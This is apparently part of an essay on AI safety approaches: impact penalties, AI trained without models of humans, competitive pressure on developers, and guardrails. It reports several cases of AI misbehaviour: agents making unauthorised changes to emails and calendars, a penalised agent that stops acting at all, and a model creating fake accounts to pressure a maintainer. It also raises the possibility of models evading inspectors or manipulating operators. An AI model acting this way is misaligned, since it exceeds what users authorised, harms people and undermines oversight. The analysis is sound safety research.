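Shah's main objection again relies on counting bits. The rule "Other things being equal, prefer plans with little impact" contains only a few. In the pump example, this rule might rule out the 512 most disruptive designs. An AI that mistook it for a complete goal would treat it as if it supplied all ten bits and choose the least disruptive option, which is usually to build nothing. The SafeLife agent that stopped moving shows how this can happen.

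Shah was more hopeful about inferring preferences from the state of the world, as the robot did with Alice's vase. That method supplies more bits of information and treats them as evidence, but it requires a model of the human. Shah also doubted that any penalty could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful things. For example, a robot that cares for the elderly is meant to change many lives, so a strong penalty might forbid even designing one. Turner replied that researchers had wrongly dismissed similar problems as unsolvable before, but didn't claim that the penalty method was ready for very powerful AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who had helped develop an earlier penalty, agreed with Shah that a useful penalty probably can't be neutral about values.

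*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs, even though they had been told to ask. One user asked an assistant to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice had sent two with that subject. Forwarding either would change the assistant's abilities about equally, so attainable utility preservation would not help it choose the right one.

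The models in this test are no longer the newest, and they knew a great deal about people, so the figures don't measure the harm from blindness. The test's scoring method suggests an alternative to a general penalty. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program flagged any others without modelling the user. A blind assistant could follow such a list, but somebody would have to write one for every job.

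*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from evaluators. These evaluators may be language models, which would reintroduce models of humans. Penalties that use no models of humans seem to add only a few suitable tasks, mostly physical jobs where the damage appears soon and nearby.

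### Whether blind systems could help align later ones

Hubinger objects that STEM AI can't help to align other AIs, which would also limit its usefulness. A listener to the 2021 conversation raised the related problem that even if a blind system's inventions put its owners in charge of the world, those owners would still have to make later AI safe.

Garrabrant answered with a proof of concept. In an idealised version of iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who pass on smaller parts in turn. This tree of people would be too large to run, so researchers would train an AI to imitate it, and the imitation might go wrong. A blind AI could invent computers and brain scanners powerful enough to run the real tree. Garrabrant thought running the real tree would be a lot safer than imitating it, and noted that the only obstacles are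 computing power and technology.

Garrabrant did not recommend the plan, and its obvious weakness is that the tree might not give good answers. Donald Hobson expected a small tree to roughly preserve human values, but a large one to fill up with ideas that spread well for the wrong reasons. Another listener thought even that was too optimistic. The example shows that a blind system could help with alignment indirectly, but people would still have to do the part that concerns human values. The same computers would also make dangerous AI cheaper to build.

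### Whether developers would accept the loss

A commenter on Arbital's entry about the behaviorist genie wrote that it would be shocking if people gave up so much ability for safety. The commenter thought this would require both extraordinary coordination and the failure of every other reasonable approach. The commenter also doubted the benefit, because an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has something deeply wrong with it already. Garrabrant's argument about oversight partly answers the second point, because it is about what an overseer can detect, whether or not the system suddenly turns bad.

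Shah similarly thought that blindness would matter mainly if one developer got far ahead of the others, or if the whole world agreed not to build dangerous AI. Otherwise somebody would build a more useful system that wasn't blind. Even a developer with a large lead would have to rely on human plans, because a blind AI couldn't predict how society would respond to the plans it made.

Much smaller losses can deter developers too. A list on Turner's website, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, includes competitive pressure to drop safety measures that add computing or training time. In the SafeLife experiments, training took 8 hours of processor time per trial with the penalty and 6 hours without it. Developers also tend to choose whatever is easiest. Garrabrant suggested that AI would have developed without much human modelling if nobody had worried about safety. Shah replied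 that people would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant accepted this.

Hubinger was more optimistic about demand. An AI that solves purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and might cure major illnesses. Someone who wants AI mainly for those benefits might be content with a system that can't do anything else.

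The evidence from 2026 favours the competitive objection in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November came from Levent Alpöge's work with Claude, a general model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The best results from systems trained mostly on formal material are still at the level of school olympiads. Claude Mythos Preview, another general model, broke the HAWK signature scheme. Knowledge of people is not itself useful for either task. But human writing also teaches a model mathematics and ways of reasoning, so a developer who leaves it out gives up much more than knowledge of people, and may be unable to build a competitive system even for a task that tolerates blindness very well.

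Nobody has spent a comparable amount on training a blind system, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in spending. But a company that already has a general model has little reason to pay for a second one that can do less.

The objection is much weaker in narrower fields. OxiGen designs crystals without learning from human prose, protein design programs work mainly with sequences and structures, and Google's cooling system learned from sensor readings. Each can learn from a simulator, a large set of measurements or a simple physical target. Developers have adopted such systems because they work well, whether or not they cared about the safety benefits of blindness.

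### Guardrails that understand people

Some researchers think leaving people out is a mistake even on safety grounds. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody can reliably predict what a large neural network will do in untested cases, so it needs a separate guardrail that can veto harmful outputs. Because an AI's actions can affect society as much as the physical world, the guardrail has to model people's relationships and mental states as well as physics. Worden calls this a daunting research challenge, since theories of human behaviour are far less reliable than theories in natural science. A guardrail that allowed for this uncertainty would have to block more actions.

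This is a good argument about an AI that talks to the public or acts on its behalf, but a much simpler guardrail can be enough for tasks that don't depend on people. Lean rejects invalid proofs without a model of any person or a theory of the network that wrote them. Worden also accepts that a neural network is safe to use in scientific research if a competent scientist critically checks its outputs, though that seems too permissive when the output could help someone make a weapon.

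The two approaches are compatible, because the guardrail can model people while the AI that does the work stays blind to them. For example, a blind system could design a refrigerant, and a separate guardrail system could estimate how many people will dump their old refrigerators. The guardrail might still manipulate its operators, so Garrabrant's worry about oversight would apply to it. Worden wants to build it from conventional software instead of a neural network, which would at least make its human model easier to inspect.

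### Steering AI without making it blind

After the conversation, Shah was slightly more interested in AI without human models, but still would not have put resources into it. Shah still preferred to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and doing so needs little technical research.

Steering avoids most of the competitive objection, because developers can keep using human text and the general models that learn from it. It also doesn't depend on tools that detect whether a network is thinking about people. But it loses the advantage Garrabrant valued most, that any thought about people in a blind system is a warning sign. An overseer should expect a general model designing a bridge to think about the people who will cross it, and has to judge whether the model is also thinking about how to get the design past an inspector.

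A technical task may not keep a general model away from people, either. During a computer security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real maintainer. The instructions didn't include persuading anyone, but a person was an obstacle to the model's goal. Steering should work better when a program checks the result and the AI can't contact anyone, as when a prover works offline in Lean.

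Companies also earn a lot from advertising, so they are unlikely to keep AI out of it voluntarily. The EU AI Act gives them little reason to choose engineering instead, because its high-risk list doesn't include product advertising.
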